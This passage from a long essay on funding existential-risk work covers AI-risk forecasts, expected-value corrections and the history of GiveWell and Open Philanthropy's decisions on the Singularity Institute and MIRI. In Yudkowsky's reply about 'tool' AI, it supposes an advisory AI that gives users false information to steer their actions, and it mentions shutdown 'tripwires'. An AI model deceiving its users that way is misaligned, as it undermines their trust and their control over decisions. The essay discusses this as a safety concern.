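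The newest forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if it can match or surpass the best humans by then. The chance of extinction would be lower in both cases.

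Definitions can change an estimate more than the choice of experts does. The same panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody acts over the next five years. It defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Using such a figure as the probability of extinction would greatly overstate the benefit of preventing extinction.

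The way a question is asked also affects the estimates. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom had already thought the question through.

The next table shows how these disagreements affect a cost estimate. It assumes, as Lewis's reader did, that $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of the risk from AI.

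| Whose estimate | Risk from AI by 2100 | Cost of one basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group, 2023 (existential catastrophe) | 20% | $50 million |
| AI experts, upper quartile, 2022 (extinction) | 12% | $83 million |
| AI experts, median, 2022 (extinction) | 3% | $330 million |
| Superforecasters, median, 2022 (extinction) | 0.38% | $2.6 billion |
| AI experts, lower quartile, 2022 (extinction) | 0.25% | $4 billion |
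| Sceptical group, 2023 (existential catastrophe) | 0.12% | $8.3 billion |

If the risk is ten times smaller, reducing it by one basis point costs ten times as much. For a donor who counts only people alive today, the research does as much good per dollar as the best health charities if it costs $4 billion per basis point. If the worried group's median estimate of the risk is right, the research does 80 times as much good per dollar as those charities, and if the sceptics' median is right, it does about half as much.

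The two unknowns may partly offset each other. Someone may think the risk is high because the problem is almost impossible to solve, in which case a billion dollars would remove a smaller share of that risk.

### Should anyone use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, as car insurers do, or by using a reliable theory. Asteroid researchers can do both, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. For extinction from AI, there are no similar cases and no such theory. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would describe current AI, not the future AI that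 people are worried about.

That leaves personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's record reveals almost nothing about how well they judge rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. To tell the two apart with 95 percent confidence, an evaluator would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

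Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who find AI alarming are more likely to study its dangers. They think a democratic government owes its citizens a better justification than a hunch before it restricts what they may do. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and expect such restrictions to increase existential risk.

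One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. This is a good reply, and it also applies to funders, since a foundation that refuses to fund AI safety because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk were low.

The point about democratic legitimacy is weaker for a private foundation, which mostly spends its donors' money and cannot restrict anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision makers, but their doubts about reliability still apply.

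Another reader pointed out that a funder needs to know how much a grant changes the risk, and that better forecasts of the risk would not settle this. AI companies will try to make their products controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask, so it is hard to say what the risk would be without safety work.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

A funder that has to use a rough estimate can at least discount it. Karnofsky explained how in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was objecting to donors who ranked charities by rough calculations, including some who held that saving humanity is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success makes existential-risk charities the best.

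Such rankings ignore how reliable each estimate is. Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by treating every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66. A new beer with a single five-star review therefore scores only about 3.8, while one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.9.

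Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for charities. The funder starts with a prior, meaning its beliefs about projects of this kind before it sees the estimate. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, and the funder measures everything from the average of the prior, then

adjusted estimate = estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

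The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average.

Cost-effectiveness varies so much that it is natural to apply the formula to powers of ten. Suppose that a project's supporters claim it does 1,000 times as much good per dollar as a typical project. That is 10³, so the estimate is 3. The funder's prior has a standard deviation of 1, which means that about two thirds of projects are between a tenth and ten times as good as the typical one. The error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 2, so the claim could easily be 100 times too high or too low. Then

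3 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.6

and 10^0.6 is about 4. The claimed advantage of 1,000 times has shrunk to about 4 times. A funder that simply cut the claim by 90 percent, which sounds cautious, would still have believed in an advantage of 100 times.

The result depends heavily on the prior. The table shows how much of the same claim remains under other assumptions. Both standard deviations are in powers of ten.

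| Standard deviation of the prior | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1 | Error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 250 times | 32 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 660 times | 250 times | 32 times |

BeerAdvocate can calculate its average from millions of reviews, but nobody has comparable data on existential-risk projects. It is also unclear whether to average projects on the same risk, all research projects, or all charities. Karnofsky thought that formal priors leave out most of what people know, and he preferred to rely openly on intuition, though he admitted that it can be an excuse for believing what one wants.

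Ord agreed that rough estimates need adjusting but disputed the shape of the prior. He thought a bell curve, which makes extreme results very rare, was the wrong distribution for cases involving existential risk. Karnofsky answered that the bell curve was a more reasonable approximation than Ord allowed, and that most of the argument did not depend on it.

The shape of the distribution matters even in the worked example. The advantage of 4 times is the median of the adjusted range. The average is about 33 times, because there is a small chance that the project is thousands of times better than a typical one. A funder that maximises expected value should use the average. However, the same prior gives a randomly chosen project an average of 14 times, so the supporters' claim has raised the project's expected value by a factor of only about 2.3. If very large successes are more common than a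 bell curve implies, the averages are higher.

Agreement between independent estimates justifies a smaller discount. If four independent calculations all gave 1,000 times, the error would halve and the adjusted advantage would rise from 4 times to 32. Models that use the same survey of experts would not count as independent.

One of Karnofsky's readers defended explicit calculation by arguing that the best projects may be many orders of magnitude better than ordinary ones, a difference that intuition tends to miss. Amodei thought people tend to forget their own caveats once they have a number. Both are probably right, which is a reason to calculate and then discount the result.

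### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the project with the highest estimate adds another error. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. A project reaches the top of the list partly because it is good and partly because somebody overestimated it.

The effect grows with the number of projects and the size of the errors. Suppose several projects are equally good and each estimate has the error used above, a standard deviation of two powers of ten. The project with the highest estimate will typically look about 50 times as good as it is if there are three projects, and over 1,000 times as good if there are ten. A funder that reviews dozens of proposals should therefore expect a few extremely high estimates even if no proposal is exceptional.

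People rarely allow for this effect. In the four studies in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers behaved as if unaware of it and expected too much from the options they chose.

Smith and Winkler recommend the same kind of adjustment as Karnofsky, which removes the bias if the prior is right. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst objects that the adjustment requires data comparing past estimates with measured results, which nobody has collected for most causes. The analyst also doubts that every kind of ignorance should be expressed as a number. One atheist might put the chance that an all-powerful god exists at 10 percent and another at 0.001 percent, and neither could explain why. The analyst recommends supporting projects that look good under several models, and projects with observable results.

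GiveWell discounts the inputs of its models because its staff find it easier to judge whether one effect is plausible than whether a final figure is. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* gives the example of a trial in which treating children for worms raised their adult incomes. GiveWell cuts the reported effect by 87 percent, because nobody has replicated it and it seems implausibly large. Its staff also rejected a critic's proposal to rank programmes by a pessimistic value, such as the 20th percentile, because they thought it would discount for the same doubts twice.

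Existential-risk funders could adjust the share of the risk that applicants claim their projects would remove in the same way. But GiveWell admits that it usually cannot check whether its adjustments make its estimates more accurate, and existential-risk funders have even less evidence to check theirs against.

### Pascal's mugging

These corrections matter most when somebody multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous value. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm people if the victim refuses. The threat is almost certainly empty, but however small a probability the victim gives it, the stranger can name a number of people so large that, by expected value, the victim should pay.

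Some arguments for existential-risk work rely on very large estimates of the number of future lives. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, the philosopher David Thorstad quotes Bostrom's calculation that there could be at least 10¹⁶ future human lives even if humanity never leaves Earth. On that figure, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 100 million lives.

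Karnofsky's formula gives a way to refuse the mugger. Suppose the victim's prior is a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in the mugger's claim is as large as the claim itself. A claim of size X then has an adjusted value of X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001, so the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. This result depends on the bell curve, because large claims would keep more of their weight under a prior that makes enormous outcomes less rare.

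Defenders of existential-risk research argue more simply that the probabilities are not tiny. The median forecasts of extinction by 2100 were 1 and 6 percent, and even the sceptics in 2023 put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 830.

This answers only part of the objection, because a donor pays for a change in the risk, and one grant changes it very little. Zhang would fund a well-supported project at $100 million per basis point of risk reduction. At that price, a $2 million grant has a one in 500,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the $1.85 billion that AI safety donors expect to give in 2026 has a chance of about one in 540.

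But a small probability is not in itself a reason to refuse a grant. Governments pay to track asteroids even though the chance of a large impact in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. Few people consider this foolish, because astronomers know roughly how often impacts happen. The mugger's claim deserves no weight because nothing supports it. A grant with one chance in 500,000 should be taken seriously if somebody can explain step by step how the work would lower the risk. If the only argument for the grant is that the future is so large that any chance will do, it has little more support than the mugger's claim.

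### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

The enormous value these calculations place on reducing existential risk is also disputed. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that leading estimates mix up the risk in one period with the risk over all time, leave out the dangers that would remain, and assume too many future people.

Bostrom's figure illustrates the confusion about time. If a billion people were alive on Earth at any moment for a billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives in total. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in every one of those ten million centuries. An improvement of a millionth of a percentage point is therefore much harder to achieve than it sounds.

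A project today can more plausibly lower the risk for this century only. Suppose that the risk is r in every century and that a century of human life has value v. Humanity can then expect to last 1/r centuries, so its future is worth v/r. If a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk, its value is

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

If existential risk stays the same from century to century, removing all of it for this century would be worth no more than one century of human life, because humanity would face the same danger again in the next. The level of risk cancels out of the estimate, since a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the expected future. A persistently high risk is therefore not in itself a reason to expect enormous benefits from reducing it, though people who think the risk is high often treat it as one.

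In an invented example, if the risk is 20 percent every century and 10 billion people are born in each, humanity can expect five more centuries, or 50 billion lives. Removing a basis point of risk now then saves 5 million lives in expectation. Newberry's assumptions imply 10 billion lives saved, which is 2,000 times as many. Matheny's figure of 1.6 million years for humanity's expected future would require a risk of about 0.006 percent a century, far below what either experts or superforecasters expect for this century.

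Reducing any one danger is worth less when there are others. If AI posed a risk of 1 percent a century and nothing else threatened humanity, permanently halving that risk would extend the expected future from 100 centuries to 200. If other dangers added 19 percentage points, the same halving would extend it only from 5 centuries to about 5.1.

Estimates of the number of future people often assume that the population will be as large as the Earth or the solar system can support, but it could shrink instead. If each generation were a tenth smaller than the one before, all future generations together would contain only nine times as many people as the present one, even without a catastrophe.

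Longtermists usually reply that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low, perhaps because people have settled other planets or because safe AI protects them. If the risk in the example fell to 0.01 percent per century after this one, the survivors could expect 10,000 more centuries. Removing a basis point of risk now would again save 10 billion lives.

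The arithmetic of this reply is sound, but it assumes that the risk would fall by a factor of 2,000 and stay low, which is hard to test. Settlements on other planets would protect against asteroids and probably against pandemics, but a hostile AI might be able to follow people there.

The reply can matter even to a funder who is unsure of it. In the example, a 10 percent chance that the time of perils will end makes a basis point worth about 1 billion lives, 200 times as many as under constant risk. Nearly all of that value depends on one guess about the distant future, and the lower the probability guessed, the more the argument resembles Pascal's mugging. Donors who count only people alive today can ignore the dispute, because for them a basis point is worth 800,000 lives either way.

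### Harm and self-interest

Most of the models leave out the chance that research makes things worse. In Jones's formula, for example, extra spending can only lower the risk. But a study of how a virus could evade vaccines might help somebody build such a virus, and a method that makes AI more reliable might make it more profitable and so speed up its development. Restrictions on AI, which some safety groups campaign for, would increase the risk if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

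Even a moderate chance of harm can greatly raise the estimated cost of reducing risk. Suppose a $10 million project has a 60 percent chance of lowering existential risk by one basis point and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. Counting only the good outcome gives an expected reduction of 0.6 basis points, at about $17 million per basis point. Subtracting the expected harm leaves 0.2 basis points, at $50 million per basis point. If harm were as likely as benefit, the expected reduction would be zero, and the project would not be worth funding at any price.

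GiveWell's model of bed nets in Uganda includes a line for additional benefits and downsides. A model of existential-risk research could include one too, but the entry would be largely a guess.

Many estimates also come from people who would receive the money, as in the comparison of resilient foods with AI safety, or from people who share their outlook. About 42 percent of the experts in the 2022 tournament, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement supplies much of the field's money and staff. Open Philanthropy, which also funded AI safety work, paid for the 2023 study, and its staff helped to find the worried experts. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential-risk and AI safety work gave a median chance of 25 percent that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100.

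The estimates may still be honest. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to work on preventing one, so they would give high estimates even if nobody paid them. But besides money, they may be tempted by the prospect of being important. One reader of the 2023 study remarked that if the worried experts are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent. A funder can test for such bias by having people with nothing to gain choose their own inputs and seeing whether the decision changes.

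### What a careful estimate can still do

An estimate that is useless for deciding how much to spend on a project may still be good enough for comparing two projects. Projects that address the same danger share the most disputed input, the size of that danger, so it cancels out of the comparison. If one AI project would remove twice as much of the risk as another for the same money, it is twice as good whether the risk is 20 percent or 0.12 percent. The size of the danger does not cancel out when a funder compares AI projects with projects on nuclear war or malaria.

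Writing a calculation down also shows where people disagree. Lewis's reader disagreed with Lewis mostly about what $1 billion would achieve, so arguing about the danger would not have brought them much closer.

A model can also show which input most needs checking. In GiveWell's model for Uganda, bed nets do 18 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, with a likely range of 7 to 27 times. The share of young children who die of malaria could easily be 0.3 or 0.9 percent, while the share of those deaths that nets prevent is less uncertain, at 45 to 58 percent. Better data on deaths would therefore improve the estimate more than another trial of nets.

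It often helps to calculate how large an input must be for an existential-risk grant to be worthwhile. Suppose that a $10 million project would remove one part in 10,000 of the risk from AI, and that the funder counts only people alive today and will pay up to $4 billion per basis point of risk reduction. The grant is worthwhile if the risk is at least 0.25 percent. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster both put it higher, so the funder need not decide between them. If the project would remove only one part in 100,000, the risk must be at least 2.5 percent, and the grant is worthwhile on the experts' median but not on the superforecasters'. In this case the funder should first find out how much of the risk the project is likely to remove, because the answer may make the dispute about the size of the risk irrelevant.

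## Why might a funder accept the cause and refuse the organisation?

A funder may be convinced that a danger is large, that money can reduce it and that the field deserves a bigger budget. It still has to answer six questions before it grants a particular request:

- Could the organisation's approach work?
- Can its people carry it out?
- Would the next dollar do good, and not only the average one?
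- Would somebody else have paid anyway?
- Could the same sum buy something better?
- Might the work do harm?

### From the field to the grant

Suppose everyone agrees that engineered viruses have a 2 percent chance of ending humanity this century and that research could lower that chance. A hypothetical organisation, the Harbour Institute, asks for $2 million to build a device that detects unknown viruses in airport air.

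The 2 percent does not show that such a device could tell a dangerous virus from thousands of harmless ones. Even if it could, Harbour's researchers might have spent their careers on disease statistics and never built an instrument. Harbour might already have enough money for the prototype, so the new grant would mostly pay for a nicer building. A defence ministry might be about to fund the project, or another team might be able to build the same device for half the price. Harbour might also publish a list of the viruses its device misses, which would help an attacker choose one.

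A funder can only settle these points by looking at Harbour. Karnofsky similarly complained, in the discussion under GiveWell's 2010 post, that most arguments he heard for existential-risk charities would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the proposals and the people. Another reader asked what would happen if a charity that tried to reduce existential risk caused the end of life instead.

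Several fairly good answers can still add up to a refusal. Suppose that Harbour's device would remove half a basis point of risk if everything went to plan. At $2 million, that is $4 million per basis point, well within a funding bar of $10 million. Now suppose that the approach has a 50 percent chance of being sound, that the team has a 60 percent chance of making it work if it is sound, and that there is a two in three chance that nobody else would pay. Then

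0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.1

The expected reduction is a tenth of a basis point, at $20 million per basis point, and Harbour misses the bar by a factor of two. (This ignores whatever another funder would do with the money it saved.)

### The 2011 conversation

The Singularity Institute is the best-documented real case. Early in 2011, when the institute had a handful of employees, Karnofsky interviewed its staff about their work and finances. According to his notes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, was writing two books on rationality, and two colleagues were trying to publish the institute's ideas in academic journals. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month.

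Karnofsky asked whether much more money would lead to much more activity. The institute's staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding, but were thinking about better living and working quarters. Michael Vassar, who led the institute, wanted money for a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet, though the panel might not belong to the institute. A project to build safe AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but only once the institute had the right groundwork and team.

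This answer was enough to rule out recommending the institute to new donors, however important AI risk was. It did not settle whether existing donors should keep giving, which Karnofsky framed in investors' terms as whether the institute was a "hold" or a "sell".

As in 2010, he took the danger seriously but doubted that the institute's work would help. Since he knew little about AI research, he looked for outside signs of ability, such as patents, commercial products or support from leading experts, and found few. The staff explained that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had stopped work on a new programming language after deciding that it solved the wrong problem. They also worried that publishing anything useful for building AI would be dangerous.

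The worry was reasonable, but it made the institute very hard to appraise, because an incompetent institute could give the same reason for having little to show. Karnofsky suggested that the staff prove themselves on something harmless, such as translation software. The staff disagreed but said they were still discussing it.

The institute pointed to Jaan Tallinn as an impressive supporter, and Karnofsky thought a conversation with him might change his mind. Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) then discussed tools that would make AI development safer. Tallinn wanted to see "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down if its behaviour departs from what its makers expect. He admitted that such tools were hard to value when nobody knew how soon anyone would need them. Karnofsky thought this was the problem, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was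 in use.

By January 2012 the institute's representatives had implied that they could use more money after all. Karnofsky wrote under the GiveWell post that they had shown no interest in explaining how they would use it.

### The refusal of 2012

Later that year Karnofsky published his full reasons for not recommending the institute. They covered nearly every one of the six questions.

The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals fit human interests, before anybody built a machine far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky doubted that the approach could work. Even if the institute built such an AI and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof of its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if somebody switched it on. Cryptographers have decades of practice proving systems secure, and they still find proofs that are wrong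 or that prove the wrong thing.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to take it. An agent, by contrast, acts on its own conclusions. Nearly all the software he knew of worked as a tool or could do so. A highly intelligent tool might help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theory unnecessary.

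His remaining objection was that the plan depended on a sudden jump to an AI that is superior in every way. If progress came in smaller steps, less advanced AI would change the world first, and a theory written beforehand would probably be useless. He concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that any effect it did have would be to raise the risk, because the work encouraged people to build agents.

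Karnofsky had to rely heavily on his impression of the staff because, unlike a charity that distributes bed nets, the institute was not repeating something that had worked before. The staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, popular books and rationality training, and little on the theory that was supposed to be their purpose. They appeared to think themselves unusually rational, but he saw no achievements that would show it. They had published no clear goals by which anyone could judge their work. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

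Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He and the institute's own leaders rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging. If the argument were valid, a funder could skip the questions about approach and competence. The argument would also justify donating to any other institute with the same goal, including one pursuing the opposite plan.

Karnofsky also rejected the argument that donors who cared about AI risk had to support the institute because nobody else was working on it. They could instead put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable gifts until the donor recommends a recipient, and label it for existential risk. He thought this would do more for the institute's own mission than a donation, because it would give the institute a reason to improve and encourage better organisations to start. He did not want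 to take this to the extreme, since the case for the institute having some money seemed stronger to him than the case for it having as much as it did.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and agreed that many of the complaints about past competence were correct. The institute's arguments were often vague, it had not tried very hard to win endorsements, and its staff, including him, had often overestimated their rationality. Two former employees had committed the theft. The institute had won court judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars, and at least three people now checked its accounts regularly. Muehlhauser also recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he took over. Most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

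He defended the time spent on books and blogs. He argued that a Friendly AI research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had to attract people to the subject before it could find either.

He also disputed that donors should hold their money back. He argued that the institute would be easier to reform than to replace, because it already had supporters, public attention and experience in an unusual field. The reforms had cost money, he said, and withholding donations would slow them down. Some readers were unconvinced, because many of the improvements came from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit and had cost very little. Yudkowsky answered that donations had kept the institute running long enough to find Muehlhauser and take the risk of keeping him on. That is a fair defence of the earlier donations, but it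 does not show that a larger budget in 2012 would have sped up reforms that were already under way.

Yudkowsky's main reply was that a tool, meaning a program that only gives advice, is harder to make safe than it sounds. It has to choose which plans to show and how to explain them. If its designers reward it for making users understand its predictions, it may choose plans that are easy to predict over plans that are good. If they reward it for good outcomes, it may give users false information that leads them to act well. It may also recommend a DNA sequence to cure cancer that no human could check. Designing a safe tool would therefore take the same specialists as designing a safe agent.

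He also denied that the institute had ignored an obvious idea. Prominent AI researchers had proposed many different solutions, and none of the researchers he listed thought tools were the obvious one. Much software already acts without human approval, such as programs that trade shares within microseconds or adjust a car's fuel mixture. Muehlhauser added that somebody would build an agent because agents would be more useful than tools, and that even if the first six teams were careful, the seventh might not be.

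Karnofsky answered that Muehlhauser had shown how good it would be to solve the problem of AI risk, but not how likely a donation was to help. They also disagreed about what to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser mostly compared it with the few other groups working on existential risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and claimed that it was more flexible. Karnofsky compared it with every organisation that asks for donations. Muehlhauser's comparison is the relevant one for a donor who will only give to AI safety, but GiveWell had no such restriction, so it had reason to demand more.

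### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) gave up much of his earlier scepticism about AI risk and the people who had warned of it. By then he was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell.

The longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, shows that much of the 2012 refusal rested on the lack of expert endorsement. Karnofsky had assumed that an important subject would have a community of people who understood it deeply, and that if they did not endorse the institute, they probably had strong arguments against it that they had not bothered to write down. His argument about the difference between tools and agents was his best guess at what theirs were.

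After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly took no interest in these risks, or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then came out, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, because its message was much like the institute's. But it attracted a good deal of praise, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem in making AI share human values. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools.

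He came to think that no established field had the relevant expertise, so he had learned very little from the experts' silence. Progress in machine learning also weakened his technical case. With the newer methods, agents looked easier to build than tools, and it looked very hard to see how a program reached its conclusions.

Karnofsky stood by other parts of the refusal. He still rejected the argument from tiny probabilities, though he now believed that the institute's key staff did not rely on it. He had not been wrong about the institute's management either, but it had improved since 2012 and had dealt with some of his criticisms. He did not think his earlier position had been foolish or dishonest, and said that a reader who still held it might be reasonable.

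### The grants to MIRI

The Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI in 2013 and turned to full-time technical research. MIRI (2016) announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy, $500,000 for one year, on the day Karnofsky's shorter account appeared. Open Philanthropy by then regarded AI risk as an outstanding cause, yet it gave MIRI only a third of the sum it had considered.

Its staff had examined MIRI's work in unusual depth. They asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics took part in the reviews. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. The lead investigator was Nick Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about small probabilities in the comments on the 2010 post.

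The reviewers found most of the work competent but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarised the five results together as about what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers also thought this line of research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, then the fastest-advancing method, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time to discuss the work at length. If so, the poor reviews should have counted for little. But any researcher could make the same prediction to excuse weak work, and Open Philanthropy saw no better way to judge the work.

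MIRI had more urgent problems than money. It spent about $2 million a year, expected to raise $1.6 million to $2 million without a grant from Open Philanthropy, and had more than a year's spending in reserve. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let it hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against this because it had doubts about MIRI's research.

Open Philanthropy had several reasons to give MIRI something. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI, which suggested that the others might be missing something. MIRI was less likely than most applicants to get money from traditional sources. It had been writing about the difficulty of giving AI the right values since 2001, when very few others were, and its unusual pessimism might help it notice dangers other researchers overlooked.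 Open Philanthropy also gave part of the money to acknowledge the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. But it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk, and might do so again.

Open Philanthropy thought it could have defended giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 as the sum that would best signal its opinion of the organisation.

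The later grants were much larger.

| Award | Amount | Period | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Past contributions and a chance that the doubts about the research were mistaken |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very positive review of one result, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Much the same as before, with the amount set by a committee |
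| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Much the same as before, with the amount set by a committee |

In 2017, a review from a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation helped to change Open Philanthropy's decision. The researcher admired MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) explains that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. But this one review had made it more plausible that the research would prove extremely valuable, which can be enough for a funder that looks for rare large successes.

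The other reason for the increase was unrelated to MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) notes that the funder usually preferred not to exceed half, so that its grantees stayed independent and other donors stayed involved. MIRI (2020) reports that the new grant that year and the rest of the previous one came to $4.38 million a year, about 60 percent of its expected budget. Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided $1.46 million of the 2020 grant.

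Open Philanthropy published less of its reasoning as its grants to MIRI grew. It gave a long account of the reviews, the finances and the doubts behind its smallest grant, of $500,000. For the last two grants, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) and its 2020 counterpart report only that the pros and cons looked similar and that a committee combined its members' judgements to set the sum.

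MIRI later changed its strategy again, which changed the case for funding it. MIRI (2025) describes a move from technical research to warning the public about the race to build AI more intelligent than people. A funder persuaded by the 2017 review had to appraise MIRI again, because skill in mathematics is weak evidence of skill in campaigning. MIRI (2024) was unsure who would fund the new strategy.

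MIRI's appeal at the end of 2025, its first in six years, aimed for $6 million and raised about $1.8 million, plus $1.6 million in matching money. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports two later gifts, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. MIRI (2025) had expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. A donor who took the weak appeal as a sign that MIRI would soon run out of money would have been wrong within months.

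### Why good organisations still lack money

Muehlhauser later became a grantmaker and now leads a team at Coefficient Giving. In the spring of 2026 Coefficient Giving advertised for more grantmakers, explaining that it had too few to investigate all the grants it could afford. This puzzled the blogger Scott Alexander, who could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He offered the list only as a rough illustration.

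Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which sometimes hired him as a temporary grantmaker. These grantmakers spend a month or two looking at applicants and then distribute millions of dollars, mostly to groups that seem good and short of money. He asked why Coefficient could not do the same if this works, and whether the fund should stop if it does not.

Muehlhauser would not discuss particular groups, but he gave four reasons why an organisation might lack money even though Coefficient thought well of it. The table adds what each would mean for another donor.

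| Muehlhauser's reason | What it implies about quality | What another donor's money would do |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation wants a wider range of funders | Nothing bad | Pay for work that Coefficient's money cannot easily replace |
| It could do more good, but not enough per dollar to meet Coefficient's bar | The extra work is useful but not outstanding | Pay for that extra work |
| It has only recently become able to use more | Nothing yet | Let the work start sooner |
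| It is waiting for Coefficient to investigate | Nothing yet | Let the work start sooner |

Sometimes there is no gap at all, Muehlhauser added, because Coefficient has just approved a large grant and the news has not yet spread.

Outside money can be unusually valuable to an organisation that wants a wider range of funders. Suppose an organisation will take no more than half of its budget from Coefficient and has raised $2 million elsewhere. It can then accept up to $2 million from Coefficient. If another donor gives $1 million, it can accept a further $1 million from Coefficient, so the donation adds $2 million to the budget if Coefficient is willing to give the extra money. An organisation can also have funders' approval and still need money. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) appealed to donors after both Coefficient and Longview had evaluated and endorsed Forethought, a research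 group whose topics include how to improve the character of AI systems.

If the extra work falls below Coefficient's bar, a smaller donor who cannot find anything more cost-effective might still be right to fund it.

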